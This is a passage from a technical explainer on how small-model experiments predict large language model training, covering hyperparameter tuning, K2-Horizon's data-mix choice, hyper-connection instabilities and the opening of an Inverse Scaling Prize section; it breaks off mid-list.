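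This is compatible with the finding that parameter counting and warmup explain the dispute of 2020 and 2022, while decay hardly matters, because the two groups measured different things. Lourie and colleagues tested how well a law predicts the loss, whereas Porian and colleagues examined how the best split between parameters and data changes with compute. Decay considerably lowers a model's final loss but doesn't change the best model size much, and a different way of counting parameters can change the exponents while the formula still fits the losses.

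### Why small models need more tuning

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 134 million, 28.1% did. (Bits per character is the loss per character of text instead of per token, in base-2 units.)

If a share $p$ of combinations is good, the chance that $k$ random tries include at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$:

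| Combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

So the small model needs about four times as many tries for the same chance of success. A researcher who makes four tries at every size will usually tune the small models badly and the large ones decently. Like the error that misled developers in 2020, this tuning error shrinks as models grow and so distorts the trend.

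Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in the settings that noticeably affect the loss near its best value. This fell to about one in the larger models, even though they still had seven settings. A random search needs fewer tries to improve when this number is small. With $\gamma$ effective hyperparameters and $M$ random tries, the expected shortfall from the best loss shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many tries if $\gamma$ is 1 and four times as many if $\gamma$ is 4.

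Falling sensitivity helps anyone who has to choose the settings of a target run without tuning it. But 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin. If a token averages about four characters, it equals nearly 0.3 in the units of the loss formula, which is more than all the avoidable loss that the formula gives for Chinchilla. Part of the increase from 7.9% to 28.1% may be because larger models have less avoidable loss. A developer of a very large model would want to know how many settings come within 0.01 of the best, and can't learn that from experiments at 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues also didn't use µP, and they note that different scaling rules might change the pattern.

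### How far the small laws reach

The test model had 268 million parameters, eight times as many as the largest model in the fit. If data grows in proportion, that is 64 times the compute. A model with 400 billion parameters would be nearly 12,000 times as large as the largest in the fit and would take more than 100 million times the compute.

Lourie and colleagues don't recommend extrapolating that far. They fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. At large enough scales, the other two terms become negligible and the forecast is little more than this estimate, so comparing two recipes by extrapolating their curves mostly compares two imprecise estimates of irreducible loss.

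This partly reconciles the work with the survey. Small models do follow scaling laws, and poor tuning is a good explanation for why so many researchers failed to find them. But even with excellent tuning, a law fitted to small models can be unreliable for predicting the loss of much larger runs.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old design question, which was where to put a model's normalization layers. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the model to a standard size. The original transformer, the architecture behind most language models, applied them after adding each layer's result to the running total (post-norm). Later designs apply them to each layer's input, without rescaling the running total itself (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

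The new experiment used models of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, with the largest size held back to check the fitted laws. Pre-norm had 128 runs at each size. Post-norm had about four times as many at the two smaller sizes, because it was harder to tune. The experiment used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

Pre-norm had the lower loss across the sizes tested. Good settings also became much more common as pre-norm models grew, while many post-norm runs remained stuck at a worse loss. But the curves gave no clear winner when extrapolated to larger sizes. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm when each design was fitted with its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one.

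Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and performed better where they had measurements. Their choice matches current practice, but they knew the accepted answer before they started, and choosing between the two extrapolations required judgement. A more convincing test would use an open question and record the prediction before anyone trains the large model.

The method also works only for changes to the model. It assumes that models with the same loss have similar abilities, which is dependable only while the training data stays the same, so a developer choosing between datasets needs other evidence. Even with the same data, a predictable loss doesn't guarantee predictable test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks.

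## K2-Horizon in 2026: choosing training data for a 375-billion-parameter model

Most developers of large models keep their small-scale experiments private, but the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, has described how it used them. It released K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, on 3 September 2026 with open weights, code and training data (MBZUAI, 2026). The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes which decisions rested on small models. The most interesting is the choice of training data. Small models did best on one mix of text, but the team predicted that the ranking would reverse at full size and chose another.

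### A learning-rate rule for six models

The smallest model has 0.9 billion parameters and is meant for phones. The largest, the flagship, is a mixture-of-experts model that has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token. To set the learning rates, the team swept small dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) at a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. The best rate fell roughly as

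$$\eta \propto N^{-1/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in use per token, leaving out the embedding and output layers. Starting from the smallest model's rate, the rule gives values close to those the team used:

| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Rate from the rule | Rate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.00039 | 0.00040 |
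| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.00028 | 0.00030 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.00013 | 0.00015 |
| 36B (mixture of experts) | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 0.00035 | 0.00040 |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |

The rule is close to µP's. If depth stays the same, the parameter count grows with the square of the width, so $N^{-1/2}$ is proportional to one over the width. The rule also roughly agrees with the formula Zhou, Xing and colleagues fitted, $N^{-0.22}D^{-0.35}$, which becomes $N^{-0.57}$ if the data grows in proportion to the model.

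In the real runs, however, the data did not grow in proportion to model size. The 3.7B model had about 5,800 tokens per parameter and the 32B model had 680. Under Zhou, Xing and colleagues' formula, the learning rate would fall 1.6-fold between those two models if the amount of data were held constant, but the team lowered it 2.7-fold. Each model trained at only one peak learning rate, so nobody knows which value would have been better.

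The evidence for other choices was weaker. The team halved the flagship's planned batch size after testing the change on models of widths 512, 640 and 768. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 3% to 5%, but the loss on held-out text fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% at two of the widths and rose slightly at the third.

### Four loss curves with nearly the same shape

The team trained four of the models (3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B) on the same 22 trillion tokens. When they divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted the result against progress through the run, the four curves nearly coincided. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) had reported the same pattern in models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. A developer can use the common curve as a reference, since a run that drifts from it probably has a fault.

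The agreement between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the refitted loss formula for DeepMind's runs, models the size of the 3.7B and 32B ones would be 1.8% and 1.9% above their final losses, respectively, a tenth of the way through 22 trillion tokens. Curves that close would be hard to tell apart on a chart. The overlap shows that no run went badly wrong for long, but it doesn't show that the settings were the best available.

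Four of the six models trained smoothly, but this didn't predict a smooth run for the flagship. When the loss spiked, the team sometimes had to restart from a saved copy of the model well before the latest one. It did this at most 1.2 times per 100,000 steps for those four models, 3.9 times for the 7B model, and 13.8 times during the first phase of the flagship's training. Instability didn't rise steadily with size, since the 32B model was much more stable than the 7B one. Size may not be the cause, because the flagship also lacked a modified normalization layer that those four models had and that the team credits with improving stability.

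### Three candidate mixes

The team compared three mixes built from the same sources. One was heavy in web text, one in mathematics, and one in instruction data, meaning instructions or questions paired with good answers. It trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on each and averaged the scores on 13 benchmarks. It also predicted the scores of larger models trained on 20 trillion tokens:

| Mix | Web text | Math | Instruction data | Measured, 1.5B | Predicted, 3.6B | Predicted, 7B | Predicted, 31.2B |
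|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Math-heavy | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.6% | In between | In between | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| Instruction-heavy | 23.0% | 20.0% | 13.1% | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The team adopted the web-heavy mix with small changes, even though the instruction-heavy mix scored highest at every checkpoint (saved copy of the model) the team tested. It expected the benefit of instruction and math data to level off quickly and the variety of web text to help larger models more, and the predictions agreed.

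The prediction had two stages. For each mix, the team trained 33 models of 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 59 billion tokens. It measured their losses on several kinds of held-out text, such as web pages and code, and fitted a scaling law for each kind. It then extended these laws to the planned runs. The largest run used a model about 20 times the size of the biggest one in the fit and about 340 times as many tokens, which took roughly 7,000 times the compute.

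In the other stage, the team fitted a linear formula for each benchmark that predicts the score from the model's losses on ten sets of held-out text and its loss on its own generated answers. The fitting method drops any loss that doesn't help predict the score. This stage used results from earlier experiments with other data mixes, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### How far to trust the reversal

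The instruction-heavy mix's 3.9-point lead at 1.5 billion parameters is probably real. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that scores from repeat runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same data can have a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks. If all 13 benchmarks varied by that much and their errors were independent, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

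The predicted gap is harder to judge. The web-heavy mix goes from 3.9 points behind at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.2 ahead at 3.6 billion, and is then 2.3 ahead at both 7 billion and 31.2 billion. A six-point swing followed by almost no change suggests a cause other than model size, because the lead should keep growing if larger models made better use of web text. The cause could be training length, since the predictions are all for 20 trillion tokens, far more than the small models were trained on. It could also be the prediction method, if the formulas for turning losses into scores undervalue instruction data.

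Predicting the 1.5B models' scores with the two-stage method could help separate these explanations, because it would show whether the method ranks the instruction-heavy mix first, as the measured scores did. The published comparison does not include this prediction.

The team's account of the data mix doesn't compare the predictions with the finished models' scores either. Even a match would confirm only half the claim, because nobody trained a large model on the instruction-heavy mix.

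The evidence is also less direct for the 375-billion-parameter flagship. The team made no prediction for a model of that size and began training it before all the data was ready, so it was trained on an earlier mix for its first 7 trillion tokens. The team chose the mix for the remaining 8 trillion so that the overall mix would match the one used for the other models.

Still, the decision was reasonable, because the team had a plausible explanation for the reversal and the web-heavy mix scored higher on 11 of the 13 benchmarks at 31.2 billion parameters. A mistake would probably not have been disastrous, since the predicted difference between the best and worst mixes was only about two points. The team reports that adding new and varied data helped more than adjusting the proportions.

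### Why loss is a poor guide to data

For a choice between two architectures, the team could have compared losses and skipped the second stage. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, explain why. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare each model's loss on general text, $L_{\text{text}}$, with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, $L_{\text{test}}$. The two followed

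$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

where the two $E$ terms are irreducible losses and $K$ and $\kappa$ come from the fit. Models of different sizes, trained with different optimizer settings, fell on almost the same curve if they had the same training data. So did transformers and Mamba models, which have a very different architecture. Changing the data moved the models onto a different curve.

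Two models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. K2-Horizon provides an example at production scale. The 36B model, which uses a seventh as many parameters per token as the 32B model, had a slightly higher loss on the same data and scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four benchmarks at the end of pretraining (the long first stage of training, before the developer specialises the model).

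When the data differs, the developer must choose which loss to compare. In a 2025 reanalysis of published runs, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. With the same models and the same CoQA scores, RedPajama appeared better when they measured loss on C4's held-out text, and C4 appeared better when they measured it on computer code.

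Data choices are therefore harder to transfer from small models to large ones than architecture choices. A developer comparing architectures on the same data only has to predict which will have the lower loss, but a developer comparing datasets also has to know how loss translates into ability for each one. The K2-Horizon team used ten kinds of held-out text, which is much better than using one, but still assumed that formulas fitted to other data mixes would work for the three candidates.

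The link between loss and ability isn't exact even when the data is fixed. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.609 when trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.621 when trained with 0.3. After further training on reasoning tasks, the version with the higher loss did noticeably better. But some changes to the data preserve this link. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and models of all sizes fell on a single curve.

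### How often benchmark scores are predictable

Mayilvahanan and colleagues predicted the loss on correct answers, which changes more smoothly than a test score. One of their Mamba models never scored better than guessing on the ARC-Challenge science test, even though its loss on the correct answers fell along the expected curve.

Task scores often change irregularly with scale. In the reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, only 39% of tasks improved predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to predict or showed no trend. The same task could also behave differently in different experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one group's models but improved smoothly in another's, perhaps because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

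The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and one simple formula, so it is not a general success rate. More flexible methods can do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Both errors are close to the 2.3-point gap between K2-Horizon's best and worst mixes. Predictions can still rank mixes correctly if they are all off by a similar amount.

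Tasks on which small models score near zero need a different approach. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints until they can solve some of the problems, then fits a formula to model size and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero gives a prediction for the original test. In one case, a standard scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low.

Some benchmarks are too noisy for small experiments. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) defined a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and its noise as the variation between checkpoints near the end of a run, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63% of the variation in how well small models' rankings matched those of large models. Averaging scores over several checkpoints reduced the noise and improved predictions. One checkpoint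 isn't enough because a score can drop temporarily. During later training of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, the score on one exam benchmark fell by 28 points and had recovered by the next measurement, with no spike in the loss.

### Ranking datasets with proxy models

A developer may not need to predict scores if small models put the datasets in the right order. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this assumption rank invariance. Magnusson and colleagues tested it by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, all with 100 tokens per parameter. Comparing models of 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the largest, identified the better of two datasets in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

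Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better than direct ranking for the same compute. This may not count against the K2-Horizon team's decision to trust a scaling law over a direct ranking. Extrapolation is useful mainly when rankings change with scale, and the largest models in this experiment were smaller than the 1.5B models in which the team measured its ranking. The experiment therefore can't detect whether the curves for two datasets cross at 3 billion parameters, or only after trillions of tokens.

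Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, raised a different objection. Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size, whereas a developer would tune a large run's settings to the chosen dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, one with more of its repeated text removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate changed which version gave better results.

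Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

$$-\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 b$$

where $a$ measures how well the training data's gradient agrees with that of the held-out text, and $b$ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset A has $a=3$ and $b=4$, and dataset B has $a=2$ and $b=1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.28 and B by 0.195. At a rate of 1, A lowers it by 1 and B by 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

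Wang and colleagues therefore suggest ranking datasets at a very low learning rate, where the $b$ term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each. The correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones. The low rate makes the small model worse, but its rankings match the large model's more closely. This test also stopped at 1 billion parameters, and none of the models saw the same text twice.

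Repetition matters because good data is scarce. If a run of $T$ tokens takes a share $h$ from a dataset of $n$ tokens, it goes through that dataset $Th/n$ times. A run of 16 billion tokens that takes 10% from a dataset of 100 million tokens goes through it 16 times, while a trial of 1 billion tokens with the same mix goes through it once. The trial therefore overstates the value of the scarce data in the full run.

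Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the effect by mixing a small set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text estimated from a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens was off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the datasets to a sixteenth, so that the data repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. Fitting a trend to trials of two lengths worked about as well, but used 19% of the full run's tokens. They judged the models only on Wikipedia text, which probably exaggerated how much Wikipedia text seemed best in short trials.

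In *MergeMix* (2026), a data mix chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model for a later stage of training transferred successfully to a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a hand-tuned mix, but the larger model was only twice the size.

The K2-Horizon team was extrapolating much further. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, the instruction-heavy mix would need 2.6 trillion tokens of instruction data, while the small models behind the scaling laws used at most 8 billion. The large run would be far more likely to repeat such data, and the scaling laws had no term for repetition. If repetition reduced the data's value, the prediction overrated the instruction-heavy mix, and the case for web text was stronger than the two-point gap suggests.

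## Hyper-connections: a design that became unstable at 27 billion parameters

The K2-Horizon team had to restart its largest model far more often than most of its smaller ones, but couldn't tell whether size was the cause. Researchers understand more about an instability in hyper-connections, a different way of passing numbers from one layer of a model to the next. In its first tests, the design lowered the loss and made training smoother. When DeepSeek used it in a 27-billion-parameter model, the loss surged about a quarter of the way through the run.

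### From one running total to four

In an ordinary language model, each step adds its result to a running total:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the list of numbers that reaches step $l$, and $F_l$ is what the step computes from it. This is called a residual connection. Each layer has two such steps, one for attention and one for a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Because $x_l$ passes through unchanged, whatever the first layer adds reaches the last layer at its original size. This keeps training stable even in models with many layers.

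Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single running total with several, usually four, called streams:

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l F_l(r_l X_l)$$

$X_l$ has one row for each stream. The reading weights $r_l$ combine the four streams into a single input for the step, and the writing weights $w_l$ set how much of the step's output goes into each stream. The 4 × 4 mixing matrix $M_l$ replaces each stream with a weighted combination of all four. The model learns all these weights in training and can adjust them for each token. At the start of training, the mixing matrix leaves every stream unchanged.

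The layers themselves stay the same width, so the design adds little arithmetic, about 0.15% per token in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance tested the design on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, training each on 500 billion tokens. With four streams, the loss fell from 2.811 to 2.781 in the smaller model and from 2.581 to 2.559 in the larger. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters reached the same loss 1.8 times faster than its ordinary counterpart, and its score on the ARC-Challenge science test rose from 41.8 to 47.8. Eight streams were hardly better than four, and a single stream was slightly worse than an ordinary residual connection.

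The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had frequent loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss that usually subside), while the version with hyper-connections had none. A developer could reasonably have concluded that the new design was safer.

### The surge at step 12,000

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, December 2025) describes the instability in DeepSeek's larger model, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 layers that trained for 50,000 steps on 262 billion tokens. At about step 12,000, after some 63 billion tokens, the loss surged and the gradients became erratic. The run still finished, and the model beat an ordinary one on all eight tests that DeepSeek reported. But a developer couldn't count on such a recovery in a longer and more expensive run.

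Xie and colleagues traced the problem to the mixing matrices. They multiplied the matrices of successive steps together and took the largest row sum of the product, ignoring sign. This number, the gain, indicates how much the matrices together can enlarge a signal passing through the model. (The column sums do the same for gradients, which travel backwards.) An ordinary residual connection has a gain of 1, whereas the gain in the 27-billion-parameter model peaked at about 3,000.

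No single matrix has to be extreme for this to happen. Take two streams and the mixing matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.14 \\ 0.14 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both streams carry the number 1, both carry 1.14 after one step. After $k$ steps they carry $1.14^k$. Each layer mixes twice, so the depths of DeepSeek's three models would give:

| Model | Layers | Mixing steps | Total gain at 1.14 per step |
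|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 12 | 24 | 23 |
| 9 billion parameters | 18 | 36 | 112 |
| 27 billion parameters | 30 | 60 | 2,600 |

The figure of 1.14 is only illustrative, since real matrices differ from step to step, but the limit on gain per step is tighter in deeper models. To keep the total gain below 2, the average gain per step must stay below 1.029 in the shallowest model and 1.012 in the deepest.

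It isn't clear whether the smaller models showed any sign of the instability. Xie and colleagues published results at 3 billion and 9 billion parameters only for ordinary models and their repaired design, not for the original hyper-connections. Even a gain of 23 might not have disturbed the loss, because normalization layers rescale the input to each step. Measuring the gain directly would have been a better test, since it could reveal a trend while the loss still looked normal.

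Depth can't be the whole explanation either. Judging by its parameter count, ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model had 32 layers and therefore 64 mixing steps. It trained on almost twice as many tokens as DeepSeek's model without a spike. The two models differed in architecture, data and training settings, and nobody has established which difference mattered.

A later paper, *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), compared twelve designs in a 24-layer model with 15 billion parameters. The design with the lowest loss used unrestricted mixing matrices, the kind that had caused the instability at DeepSeek. A developer choosing by loss at that size would have picked it, so results from a smaller run can be misleading.

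### A repair that doesn't depend on depth

DeepSeek's repair requires every entry of a mixing matrix to be zero or positive, and every row and column to sum to one. For example:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the streams carry 2 and 0, they carry 1.8 and 0.2 after mixing. The total is unchanged, and neither stream exceeds the larger original value.

Multiplying two such matrices gives another matrix whose rows and columns sum to one, so the gain is still 1 after any number of steps. This makes DeepSeek's rule scale-independent in ICH's sense. A looser rule that allowed a gain of up to 1.05 per step would only postpone the problem, because the total gain could reach 19 after 60 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

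To apply the rule, the program makes all the entries positive and then alternately rescales the rows and the columns, 20 times in all. The result satisfies the rule only approximately, and the largest total gain in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6. The repaired design with four streams added 6.7% to training time when run with software DeepSeek wrote for it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues measured an increase of about 7% at width 6,144 but 27% at width 1,024, so a small trial would overstate the slowdown at large scale.

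The repaired model trained smoothly and finished with a loss 0.021 below the ordinary model's. It kept or improved on most of the original design's gains:

| Test | Ordinary | Original hyper-connections | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

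Across the models with 3 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the repaired design's advantage in loss over ordinary models shrank only slightly.

### Motif 3 and the writing weights

The repair limits what mixing does to numbers already in the streams, but it puts a much looser limit on what each step adds to them, because DeepSeek let the writing weights range from 0 to 2. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a larger model in which this looser limit caused trouble. The model has 314 billion parameters and 53 layers, so it mixes its streams 106 times. It trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, 48 times as many as DeepSeek's model.

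Motif Technologies found that writing weights above 1 amplified the output of one step after another. This caused outliers to build up, with a few of the numbers passing through the model becoming far larger than the rest. The company gradually lowered the upper limit on these weights from 2 to 1 during training. It started at 2 so that the weights would begin near 1, as in an ordinary residual connection. It attributes the problem to the model's "scale and depth" together, so its account doesn't show whether a smaller model with 53 layers would have had the same problem.

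The mixing matrices can also fail if the program doesn't finish balancing them. Zhang, Qin and colleagues trained a 64-layer model with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate, to imitate the strains of a very large run. The gradients of DeepSeek's repaired design spiked to about 1.9 million. At least some of the trouble began outside the mixing. In one case, a feed-forward network turned an input with a typical size of 0.3 into an output of 23,000. In another, the rows of a mixing matrix still summed to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after 20 rounds of rescaling, and the matrix enlarged numbers from about 54,000 to 75,000.

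Two versions without any mixing stayed stable in the same test. The test shows that the mathematical guarantee applies only when the rows and columns really sum to one. Because the test was deliberately extreme and combined several stresses, it isn't evidence that the repaired design would fail at normal settings.

### Whether the streams need mixing

Mixing had seemed to be the most valuable part of the design. When DeepSeek added the parts one after another, mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and learned reading and writing weights together lowered it by only another 0.005. Zhang, Qin and colleagues also tried the weights without the mixing, in their 15-billion-parameter model:

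| Reading and writing weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | None | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Unrestricted | 1.660 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Learned | DeepSeek's repair | 1.659 |
| Learned | Unrestricted | 1.657 |

Either part alone provides most of the benefit, so whichever one a developer adds first will look essential. Drug regulators reject design spaces derived from testing one variable at a time for the same reason.

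Leaving out the mixing fixes its gain at exactly 1, so there is no rescaling step that could fail. At 30 billion parameters, models with and without mixing both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for an ordinary model. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models use hyper-connections without mixing.

### Making small models fail on purpose

Some instabilities that developers first saw in very large models also occur in small ones if the learning rate is high enough. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues studied two of them in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023).

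In the first instability, attention scores grow until each token attends to only one other token, and training fails. Each score is a product of two lists of numbers, so doubling the weights that produce both lists quadruples the score. In the second, which appears towards the end of training, the model's scores for possible next tokens drift to very large negative values.

Wortsman and colleagues trained models at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and reproduced both failures, the second in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. The remedies that developers had used in large models also worked in small ones. Normalizing the two lists before multiplying them let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train even at a rate of 0.3. Without this normalization, larger models failed at lower learning rates. µP kept the best learning rate steady, but training at high rates still required the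 normalization.

They also used attention scores to predict a failure. Every run whose largest attention score passed about 10,000 had diverged, so they plotted this score against model size, extended the curve, and concluded that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained the model, and it diverged with a score close to the predicted one. The score therefore showed how close a successful run had come to diverging.

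However, the danger level depends on the recipe. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, put it at about 4,000 for high learning rates, because they measured the score earlier in shorter runs. When random tokens in the training text caused the divergence, the danger level was only about 1,800. Both figures held at 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. A developer can therefore calibrate such a warning on small models, but must recalibrate it for each recipe and each kind of failure.

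Small models can also help explain a failure. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) studied the drifting next-token scores in models with 16 million to 221 million parameters. The output layer has a list of weights for each token, called its output embedding. During training, all these embeddings shift in a common direction, which can make every score large, and computers round large numbers more coarsely. If one token scores 128.5 and ten others score 128, the first should have a probability of 14.2%, but rounding its score to 128 lowers this to 9.1%.

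Stollenwerk and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average embedding from every embedding after each training step. This shifts all the scores by the same amount, which keeps them small without changing the probabilities. It kept training stable at high learning rates and did better than the most widely used remedy, which penalises large scores. They expect it to work in large models but haven't tested it there.

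### Loss spikes and failures that depend on chance

Wortsman and colleagues and Zhang, Garg and colleagues both studied lasting divergence, not loss spikes. One explanation for spikes starts from the curvature of the loss. In plain gradient descent near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but lands half as far away. At a curvature of 25, each step lands 1.5 times as far away as the last. The limit is a curvature of $\lambda = 2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or 20 in this example. Curvature tends to rise during training until it passes the limit. The loss then jumps, the parameters move to a flatter region, and the curvature starts rising again. Adam has a similar limit, but Wortsman and colleagues explain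 that its loss spikes also depend on how quickly past gradients lose weight in the optimizer's running averages.

Whether a run diverges also depends on chance. Zhang, Garg and colleagues trained the same model four times on the same share of noisy data, changing only the random seed, and two of the runs diverged. They therefore repeated each experiment 20 times. In a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters, 5% noise made 15% of the runs diverge. A single trial of that recipe would probably not reveal the problem, and a developer would need 19 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If only 1% of runs diverged, it would take about 300 trials. Running this many trials is practical only with small models.

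### Failures that need depth or a long run

A high learning rate is a good substitute for model size when both push the same quantity in the same direction, as they do with attention scores. It is less likely to reveal a fault that builds up over many layers, because it doesn't add layers. For a total gain of 3,000, each mixing step would need a gain of about 1.40 in a 12-layer model, compared with 1.14 in a 30-layer model. None of these experiments shows whether a high learning rate can push the mixing matrices that far.

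A proxy model that is narrow but as deep as the target would be a more direct test. Most of the compute in a layer grows with the square of its width, so cutting the width of DeepSeek's model from 2,560 to 512 would cut each layer's compute roughly 25-fold while keeping all 60 mixing steps. Other evidence suggests that proxies shouldn't be too shallow. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding depth increased models' sensitivity to the learning rate faster than adding width did, and Zhang, Garg and colleagues found that depth made noisy data much more dangerous while width made little difference. But ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model was deep enough and still showed no problem, so the developer should measure the gain instead of waiting for the loss to surge.

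Training length is harder to reproduce with little compute. The mixing matrices start out harmless but change during training, so a short run may end before they cause instability. In its main comparison, DeepSeek trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 39 billion tokens, fewer than the 63 billion the larger model had processed when its loss surged at step 12,000. But the smaller model trained for 30,000 steps, and nobody has shown whether steps or tokens matter more.

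A developer also has to know what to measure. In its test of the repaired design, DeepSeek tracked the gain of the mixing matrices, which stayed low. But this measurement doesn't include the writing weights that later caused problems in Motif 3.

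## The Inverse Scaling Prize: tasks on which larger models did worse

A training run can go smoothly and reach the loss its developer predicted, yet produce a model that does worse than a smaller one on some tasks. This is called inverse scaling. It can happen because training improves a model's predictions of text, and for some questions the most likely continuation is the wrong answer.

In 2022, a group of researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes its rules and results.

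### The contest and its eleven winners

Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers and a chart of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, because anyone can create inverse scaling by marking wrong answers as correct. On every winning task, these people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

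The models had between 1.6 million and 280 billion parameters, and the compute they took varied by a factor of more than 100,000. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes but nothing higher, partly because no entry had shown convincingly that failing its task would cause serious real-world harm.

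McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the winning tasks:

- Memorised text overrides the instructions (four tasks). Asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", a larger model is more likely to finish the proverb in the usual way.
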